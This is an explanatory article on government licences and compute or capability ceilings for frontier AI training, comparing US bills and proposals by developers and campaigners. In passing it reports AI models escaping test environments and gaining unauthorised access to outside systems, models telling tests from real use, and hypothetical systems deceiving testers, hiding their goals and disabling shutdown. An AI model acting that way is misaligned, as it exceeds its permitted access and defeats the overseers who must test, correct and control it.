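# Government licences for frontier AI training as a way to cap capability

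## What a training licence is, and what it would mean to cap capability with one

A training licence is government permission that a company must obtain before it starts the computation that produces an AI model. The idea comes from industries such as aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the law forbids an activity until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. This is called approval regulation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three points at which a state could apply it to AI: training a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run), and providing access to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

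Since 2023, AI developers, US senators and campaign groups have proposed government licences for frontier AI training. The United States has none in force. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls on Congress to introduce them before AI companies sell shares to the public. Under most of the proposals, any applicant who met stated safety requirements would get a licence. A few would also cap the capability of licensed models, to keep it roughly at its current level while researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its designers intend.

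### Training runs and compute

Developers train a model by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights whenever the output misses its target. The whole computation is called a training run. Its main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A shorter stage, post-training, then tunes the model for particular uses. The report estimates that the computing for a frontier run, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, costs about $500 million.

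The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car travels rather than its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) would therefore occupy about 5,300 such chips for ten weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

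More compute has tended to produce better models. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in compute improves performance by a predictable amount, and that this pattern, known as a scaling law, has held while models grew a millionfold. Developers have acted on it by training with more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all.

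The scaling laws, though, predict a model's average error on its training task, and practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on simple sums. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the ability appeared quite suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and would vanish under a finer measure. That may not reassure a regulator much, because dangerous tasks are often all-or-nothing too.

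Developers can also make a model more capable without using more compute in pre-training, either through post-training or by letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of two to six each year according to estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite.

### Four kinds of control

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The state's options depend on which of four controls the law provides.

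Under registration, a company must tell the government about a training run but doesn't need permission to proceed. Officials learn who is training what and can prepare for it, but they cannot block it. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, worked roughly this way. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their security measures and safety test results. The arrangement that followed in June 2026 is weaker still, since ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

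An audit adds inspection by officials, or by outside examiners acting for them, who check the company against a safety standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes a supervisory authority that could publish its findings, impose fines and, in bad cases, shut a company out of the market. These measures all follow a breach, and the company in the example still needs nobody's consent to begin. The same is true where the law lets the state suspend a model in an emergency. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft under which a federal judge could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of grave harm. The government would have to show danger under that draft, whereas a licence requires the applicant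 to show safety, and this difference will often decide the outcome in cases of real doubt.

With a release licence, the company may train its model freely but may not deploy or sell it until the agency consents. Governments regulate medicines this way. Because the agency can test what the finished model does, this control offers the best evidence of the four, but it applies only after the model exists.

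Under a training licence, the regulator decides before the run begins. If it refuses, the model is never trained, but it also has no model to test when making the decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how a country might introduce licensing in stages, from advance notice of large runs, to a compulsory risk assessment, to pre-approval like that already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The assessment would cover the capabilities the developer expects, its information security and its plans for testing, all of which are forecasts or promises. Compute is one of the few firm numbers available at this stage because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts.

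The last two controls are easy to confuse. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that has been described as both. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes it as requiring federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, which would be a release licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as requiring a permit to work on such systems at all, which would be a training licence and, unlike a release licence, could keep a model from existing.

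### Why some authors want control before training

Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why a release licence may come too late. Before a model is released, thieves can steal it and insiders can leak it. Developers also use models internally, or give them to outside testers, well before any public launch. Some models may never be meant for the public, only for making things the company sells. Their example of a leak is LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared in February 2023 only with researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

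Events in 2026 added a further reason by showing that models can do harm without being released. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes how OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta acknowledged a similar case. However, these incidents are a better argument for securing tests than for refusing training runs, since properly isolated test environments might have prevented them all.

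Another difficulty is the reliability of the tests on which a release licence would rest. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. This weakens the main advantage of a release licence, which is that examiners can test the finished model.

Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities. The development licence they have in mind would require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They do not conclude from the reasons for acting before training that the state should cap capability, and one can accept all of those reasons without wanting a cap.

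### Trigger threshold and ceiling

A law might set a trigger threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a company must apply for a licence to do a training run, and a ceiling of 10^27, above which the agency must refuse a licence whatever safeguards the company offers. A company planning a run of 10^24 FLOP would not have to apply. At 10^26 it would have to apply, and would get its licence if its precautions were good enough, but at 2 × 10^27 the agency would have to refuse.

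Without the higher number, the licence is a conditional one. Runs of any size can go ahead if the applicant meets the requirements, so capability rises as fast as applicants can meet them. Requirements too strict for anyone to satisfy might hold capability down for a while, but only until the first application succeeded.

Most compute thresholds in public debate trigger obligations rather than limit training, and many do not trigger a licence requirement. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models whose developers must run evaluations, report serious incidents and secure their systems, but it does not require them to get permission to train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes tiered proposals with a higher threshold above which no development may take place. Some of these proposals exempt a multinational safety consortium, and others exempt runs with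 strong evidence of safety. Exempting runs on evidence of safety removes most of the cap's effect, because applicants can again exceed the threshold by arguing that their run is safe.

The figure of 10^27 FLOP is only an example, but a ceiling at that level would soon restrict developers. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the example ceiling. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months. Many developers do not publish how much compute they use, so one may have exceeded the ceiling already.

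A ceiling in FLOP would also have to come down over time to hold capability level, because algorithms become more efficient. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10^27 today. The alternative is to define the ceiling by capability itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That states the aim directly, but an agency cannot measure a model's capability before the model is trained.

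Heim and Koessler would object on principle to a compute ceiling. They support using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding which restrictions a model finally faces, because it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A defender might present a ceiling as such a precaution, but the evidence for lifting it would have to come from models below it.

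### The case for a ceiling and the case against

People who want a cap on capability usually start from the way engineers make any new technology safe, which is to build it, watch it fail and repair it. AI developers work this way now. When users find a way to make a released model misbehave, the developer retrains it. This method works only if someone can still make repairs after a failure, which might not be true of a system far more capable than its developers. If its goals differed from theirs, it could hide the difference during testing and resist correction afterwards. Alignment methods that had worked on weaker systems would then face their first real test when an error would be permanent.

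On this view, holding capability near human level gives people more time. Systems at that level are capable enough to show the failures that matter, such as deceiving testers, but people can still switch them off and change them. Those who hold this view also think a conditional licence is not enough, because its conditions would rest on tests, and they expect tests to fail on precisely the systems where failure cannot be undone. The Common Dreams article makes a legal version of this point, though in support of licensing generally. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm later, which is untrue of a catastrophe on the largest scale.

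The value of a ceiling depends largely on whether lessons from correctable systems carry over to stronger ones. If systems well above human level fail in ways that weaker systems never do, a ceiling delays the dangerous attempt to build them without making it safer. The 2026 incidents do not settle this question, because models got past their developers' controls but the developers could afterwards investigate and report what had happened.

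Opponents argue that a ceiling would deprive medicine, education and science of whatever they might gain from more capable models, and that it would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones. It might also slow safety work. Anderljung and colleagues worry that regulation could burden research on reliability.

Licensing also faces a political objection, because an agency that decides who may train the most powerful models holds a great deal of power over the companies that build them, and perhaps over everyone who comes to depend on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building controls into chips, observes that a rule identical for everyone gives its makers little arbitrary power over any one actor. By that standard, a flat ceiling is less worrying than a conditional licence, which leaves more room for case-by-case judgement. But somebody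 still has to set the ceiling, move it and look for violations, and Wilkins reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would give the head of a new department complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure.

Others doubt the danger. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and would by default apply existing law to AI sector by sector. He also asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit without a clear and enforceable definition, and the same question applies to a cap on capability. Someone who takes the danger seriously may still expect better algorithms to make models more capable without exceeding any compute limit set in FLOP.

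### What a licence needs in order to work as a cap

Even if a ceiling on capability is desirable, a licence could deliver one only if it met four conditions at once, because doing well on one does not make up for failing another.

A licensing rule that counts only pre-training will miss models that gain their ability in post-training or from longer computation during use. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements increasingly come from those two sources. The agency also has to be able to refuse runs above the ceiling. If its statute entitles every applicant who meets a list of requirements to a licence, the agency will have to approve a run above the ceiling whenever the applicant meets them.

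To cap capability, refusing a licence has to stop the training run. Sanders and Casar rely on penalties, including prison terms of up to twenty years, which deter a company only to the extent that it expects the run to be discovered. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more direct method, in which chips would need a cryptographic licence to perform a very large training run. The licence would expire, so an authority could end permission by not renewing it.

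Finally, a licence can cap capability only if the refused training doesn't happen in another country. If the company trains the model abroad, or a foreign competitor trains an equivalent, the world's most capable system will be about as capable as it would have been without the licence, and the agency will be unable to regulate it. Sanders and Casar's proposal therefore directs the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

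## What developers and US lawmakers proposed between 2023 and 2026

Until Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, the main American proposals for controlling frontier AI would all have let a developer go ahead once it met certain requirements. None specified a level of capability that the government should refuse to allow. Lawmakers also moved away from licensing developers. In 2023 two senators proposed requiring AI companies to hold a licence, whereas a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would license only the organisations that assess AI developers.

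### The licence that OpenAI asked for

At a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses how they would bring AI under control. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would start with a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023) and could revoke licences.

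In the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too. Altman said yes, and that his company had been calling for this. He also agreed that a licensing agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Another witness, Gary Marcus, supported creating such an agency without reservation. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think one was necessary, since existing regulators could deal with many of the issues. When Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded only that some tools might need them.

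Altman (2023) was more guarded in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. He suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, which could describe a strict regime or a very mild one. Companies would have to test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results. A wide range of experts would help write the standards and keep them up to date. Altman did not say where the threshold should lie, what finding would justify a refusal, or how an agency could apply a capability threshold to a model that had not yet been trained.

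Nothing in Altman's testimony suggests a ceiling on capability, and his account of how OpenAI makes models safe fits poorly with one. He told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. But he wrote that a company cannot anticipate every misuse or failure, and that learning from real use is vital to building safer systems. OpenAI therefore released each new model to gradually larger groups of people and made corrections along the way. Developers could still learn this way from models below a ceiling. But a conditional licence is much better suited to the company Altman described, which expected to keep building more capable models and to take more precautions each time.

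Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, published its own blueprint for governing AI later the same month. It too asked for licences for highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks and test the models before release. A company that met these requirements to the regulator's satisfaction could then train a larger model.

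### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, outlined legislation in September 2023. The outline, published by Blumenthal's office, calls for "a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". The regime would apply to companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

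The framework gives the conditions for a licence in part of one sentence. Licensing requirements should "be conditioned on developers maintaining" programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions all concern how a company works, so a company with good programmes would meet them whatever it proposed to train. The framework names no level of compute or capability at which the oversight body should refuse a licence, and it mentions GPT-4 only as an example of a model whose developer needs one.

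The wording also suggests that the licence would belong to the company and not to a particular training run, since a developer "maintains" a programme over years and can test a model before deployment only after training it. On that reading, the licence would resemble an airline's operating certificate, which covers all its flights. The oversight body could audit a company, and presumably withdraw its licence if the programmes lapsed, but it would have no set point at which to review a planned training run and refuse it. A law could add one, although the two senators did not ask for it.

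The framework relies on the oversight body and lawsuits for enforcement. People harmed by an AI system could sue its maker, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. State attorneys general might also enforce the rules. The framework gives no figures for fines. It also covers export controls, transparency, children's safety and a public database of incidents, and requires strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

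Licensing got no further than this in the Senate. When Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on frontier models two years later, it had no licensing requirement.

### From a licence to a veto over release

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower framework that covered only extreme risks, meaning the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and would need a licence before release. Safer models could be distributed more widely. In the previous section's terms, the framework combines registration for training with a release licence.

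The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted control at an earlier stage. Its 2024 model bill would have created a new agency and required developers to get a permit from it before training models in the higher risk categories. Of the conditional proposals, this came closest to a true training licence. A developer could still get the permit by showing that its precautions were good enough.

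In December 2024, Romney and his colleagues, now joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill covers models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations, are available to users in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development, radioactive materials or cyber capabilities.

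A company that wants to sell such a model must have followed federal standards during its development for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Before release, the company runs an evaluation designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce and submits the results with written notice of its plans. The under secretary who heads the office may open a review and has 90 days to complete it. The reviewers compare what a person could do towards building a dangerous weapon or mounting a cyberattack with and without the model. If the model adds risks that the company has not sufficiently reduced, the under secretary may prohibit its deployment. The company can then ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who must answer within 90 days.

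The review in S. 5616 is weaker than the release licence in the framework. Under the bill, release is lawful unless the under secretary objects, and the under secretary does not have to open a review. The bill does not explicitly require a company to wait for a review to end, although the Secretary could issue regulations on timing.

The office's remit is also narrow. It may require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a model that escaped its developer's control in some other way would fall outside the review. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, which excludes internal use. No official could stop a training run of any size. The bill requires the owners of very large data centres to report them, but not to seek permission.

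The sponsors wrote in the bill that the government should address extreme risks while helping American industry keep its advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new rules should not keep out new companies. A cap on capability would be hard to reconcile with keeping that advantage, at least while foreign developers remained free to exceed the cap. Romney introduced the bill on 19 December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

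### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for every AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, instead of the licence they had proposed two years earlier. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, which might include the system's code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not lawfully deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

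The bill attaches no such consequence to a bad test result. Suppose the department's testers found a model deceiving its operators and trying to disable its own shutdown mechanism, both of which are adverse incidents under the bill's definitions. The department would give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to contain the danger, but it could not forbid the release because the developer would have met all the bill's requirements.

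Hawley and Blumenthal intended the tests to supply evidence for a later law. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, and the plan would have to recommend "licensing requirements" among other measures. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, if it seemed likely to arise, which could include nationalisation. This is the closest the bill comes to a cap on capability, but drafting the options would not give officials the power to carry them out, and a later Congress would have to choose among them.

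There is a good case for this order. Congress knew little in 2025 about how the largest models behave under serious attack, and a licence written without that knowledge might set the wrong conditions. But this order also delays the permanent law. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the largest runs could be five times larger by the time the plan reaches Congress, before anyone has begun to draft that law.

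### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trahan said the bill protects the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's main licence is for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would examine the largest developers.

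The trigger threshold is presumably 10^26 operations, although the text of 22 July prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by moving computation into post-training. Computation during use would not count.

Duties increase with company size. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, one that has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, for which those figures are $5 billion and $10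 billion, must also retain one of the licensed verification organisations.

One clause requires large developers to register, though its wording resembles a training licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details, but does not describe any planned training run. The clause gives officials no power to reject a statement because they think a model is too dangerous. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day.

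The verification organisations would report on each very large developer at least every six months, covering its internal use of models as well as its public releases, and recommend corrections. The developer would have two weeks to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The organisation could not block a model itself. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

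The standard these organisations apply is the opposite of a ceiling, because greater benefits can justify greater risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the expected benefits of its model outweigh the remaining risk. A developer of an unusually capable model could argue that the model will speed up medical research and that the assessor should therefore accept more danger. Under a ceiling, that argument would be irrelevant. Many people would think it should be relevant, and this is one of the real disagreements between supporters of conditional rules and supporters of a cap.

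Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading control.

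The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination of danger, without advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The company may demand a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal for up to 90 more requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model suspended for a whole year would require a provisional order, a final order and at least three renewals. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

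Because the power covers development, it could be used to stop a training run in progress, which no official could do under S. 5616 or S. 2938. It is doubtful that it could prevent a run from starting. An order must concern a particular frontier model, which the FRONTIER Act defines as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of compute, so a company that had only announced its plans could argue that no such model existed. Even if the courts rejected that argument, the Secretary would need evidence of an impending catastrophe from a model that nobody had yet built or tested.

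Two further provisions would restrict other ways of imposing a ceiling. One would make emergency orders the only way the executive branch, including the President, could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The other would bar states from creating new requirements for outside approval of training where the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, so a state could not set up the training licence that Congress had left out. A later Congress could repeal either provision, but supporters of a ceiling would start from a worse position than before the act.

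### The proposals compared

The table covers Altman's proposal, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the three bills.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Training or release | Who decides | Grounds for refusal or suspension | Penalty | Does it set a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | An unspecified level of capability | Both | A new agency | Failure to meet safety standards | Loss of the licence | No |
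| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses | Covers developers generally; testing comes before release | An independent oversight body | Lack of the four required programmes | Enforcement by the body and lawsuits; no sums given | No |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of purpose and US access | Release | An under secretary of commerce | Insufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | Up to 10 years in prison for deploying a prohibited model; fines of up to $1 million a day | No |
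| S. 2938, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Release | The Secretary of Energy | Failure to take part in testing or supply materials | At least $1 million a day | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Presumably more than 10^26 operations, with added duties for larger companies | Development, release and internal use | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | For breaking an emergency order, up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | No |

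All three bills use a trigger threshold close to the 10^26 FLOP in the 2023 executive order. They would work poorly as caps even if Congress made that number the limit, because a cap in FLOP would have to come down over time and none of the bills lets officials lower the threshold without Congress. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce could only recommend a new definition to Congress. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose one, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold on their own authority but not lower it. Raising it makes sense for a trigger, since models that were once at the frontier become commonplace and no longer deserve the attention.

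The fines are also not large compared with the cost of training a frontier model. At $1 million a day, a company would have to break the law for 500 days before its fines matched the roughly $500 million that the computing for a frontier run costs. At $10 million a day, it would take 50 days. The threat of prison may well deter executives more, but under S. 5616 it applies only to releasing a prohibited model, and under the FRONTIER Act only to wilful breach of an emergency order. A developer that trained a very large model and kept it in-house would not risk prison under either unless the Secretary of Commerce had already intervened.

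### How the developers changed their position

Altman had turned against prior approval by the time Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval in advance would be disastrous. This did not necessarily contradict his written evidence from 2023, which mentioned licensing or registration, but it did contradict his spoken answers to Kennedy and Graham.

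Competition with other countries may explain part of the change. In 2023, when Graham raised Chinese research, Altman answered that there had to be controls with global effect, according to the Senate's record of the hearing. No such controls followed, so a domestic licence in 2025 would have bound American companies but not Chinese ones. A less charitable explanation is that a company can easily support a licence when no legislature is close to writing one. It is unclear from the two testimonies which reason mattered more.

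In September 2026 the leading developers again asked for more regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. This was not in itself a return to the 2023 licensing proposal, because rules can be mandatory without making a company wait for permission. Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties work this way.

Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. None of these measures is a government licence. Coordination on pace comes closest to a cap, because companies that agreed to slow down would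 keep capability lower than it might otherwise have been. But without a law to back the agreement, the companies would set the pace themselves, and any of them could leave.

### The law as it stands

As of October 2026, no law in force in the United States requires a licence to train an AI model of any size. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary model-sharing process, and President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is not legally binding and does not require government consent for any training run.

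The bills that might change the law have made little progress. LegisLetter's page *S. 2938* lists the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's page *US HB9925* showed the FRONTIER Act at the same stage in early September, before two House committees.

A company therefore needs no federal agency's permission to start a training run of 10^27 FLOP today. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged, a large developer would have to register, pay a fee and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It could then begin the run without approval. The government could interrupt the run for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, and for longer only after a formal finding.

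## Proposals that set a ceiling no licence can exceed

A smaller group of proposals would have the state refuse some training runs regardless of the applicant's precautions. Campaigners wrote most of them, but the Sanders–Casar bill brought the idea into Congress in September 2026. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligence, usually understood as AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks.

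Some of these proposals cap training compute, which an agency can check against a company's plans before the run begins. Others list capabilities that no model may have, which addresses their authors' fears more directly but is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI once suggested limiting how far the frontier may advance each year, so that the ceiling would rise on a schedule.

### A fixed amount of compute

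In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed banning training runs above 10^27 FLOP and limiting finished systems to 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could later agree to raise these ceilings. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

Aguirre wants to keep AI a tool. He thinks the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he would let developers keep building systems that lack at least one of these qualities. Compute is a rough proxy for this combination, because a system with all three would probably need a great deal of it.

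The limit on speed addresses a risk that a training limit does not. A company might train a model lawfully and then run it on so much hardware that it works through problems faster than anyone can supervise. The limit of 10^20 FLOP per second equals the rated output of about 320,000 A100 chips. Whether it would restrict anyone depends on how the law counted copies of a model. A company with a popular model runs many copies at once, and a regulator would have to decide when copies working together count as a single system.

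Every model whose training compute is publicly known falls below Aguirre's training limit. Researchers estimate that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit, and that Grok 4 used about half the limit. But a newer model with undisclosed training compute may have passed the limit since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the trigger in most of the American bills, would certainly be below the computation used to train existing models. Grok 4 used five times that much. If the law left the models above the ceiling alone, their owners would keep an advantage that no newcomer could lawfully match, and could extend it through post-training as long as the law counted each new run separately. If the law instead added new computation to the original total, nobody could train those models any further, even to correct a fault. The remaining option is to order the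 models off the market, which would lower the level of capability instead of holding it steady and would take away products that people already use.

A compute ceiling could still work, but its timing matters. A ceiling slightly above the compute used in frontier training is far easier to introduce than one below it, and that compute grows faster than legislatures can act. A fixed ceiling also limits capability less as algorithms improve.

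### A list of banned capabilities

ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, would combine a licence with prohibitions. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the group's founder Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets out a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years while governments build the institutions to handle it. The group then condensed its ideas on licensing into short briefs for legislators.

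ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes, which now mostly study and test models, into independent regulators. Developers would need a licence to train any model above 10^25 FLOP. They would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk that match the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit and include procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. Separate licences would cover large data centres and applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for applications that added no significant capability.

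The 10^25 FLOP threshold would trigger the licence requirement, not cap the size of a training run. A company with satisfactory plans could get a licence for a run a thousand times larger. No licence could permit a breach of the brief's four prohibitions, which would also apply to models below the threshold.

One of ControlAI's proposed prohibitions bans superintelligence directly, stating that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". Another bans any system that can escape its designated environment or reach outside networks, even with permission, where the regulator considers the extent of its access unsafe. A third bans AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. The last bans what ControlAI calls unbounded AIs, which are systems without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Only this last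 prohibition can be satisfied with evidence from the developer, which makes it the kind of condition any licensing regime might impose.

Two of the prohibitions cover things that already happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Developers also routinely use existing models to write code, produce training examples and grade answers for new ones. Read literally, the ban on AIs improving AIs would outlaw much of this work. The brief applies the ban "particularly" to systems that humans did not write directly, which includes every large neural network, because an algorithm sets the weights. A regulator would have to decide how much human direction makes the practice acceptable, and the ban's effect would depend almost entirely on that decision.

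An agency can only predict what an untrained model will be able to do, so a forbidden capability may exist by the time anyone finds it. ControlAI's proposal would let the regulator withdraw the developer's licences, delete the system and pursue a prosecution. These are serious threats, but the regulator would be deleting a model it had failed to prevent, and somebody may already have copied the weights.

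ControlAI's brief for the United Kingdom is slightly milder. It would make the AI Security Institute the regulator, under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a board that could order a model's shutdown. It does not list deletion or prosecution among the powers. In both versions, the board would also define the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing, so it could update the rules as the science changes, but it could also relax a ceiling under pressure without asking the legislature.

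### A limit on yearly growth

On 22 May 2023, six days after telling senators that he favoured licences, Sam Altman published a post called *Governance of superintelligence* with two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the leading developers would need to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Governments could set up a single project for the existing efforts to join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate each year, backed by a new international organisation.

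Such a limit acts as a ceiling within any one year, then rises the next. The post does not give a rate or explain how to measure capability. It separately proposes a threshold of capability or compute that would trigger inspections and audits but not cap capability, and it would exempt smaller models from licences.

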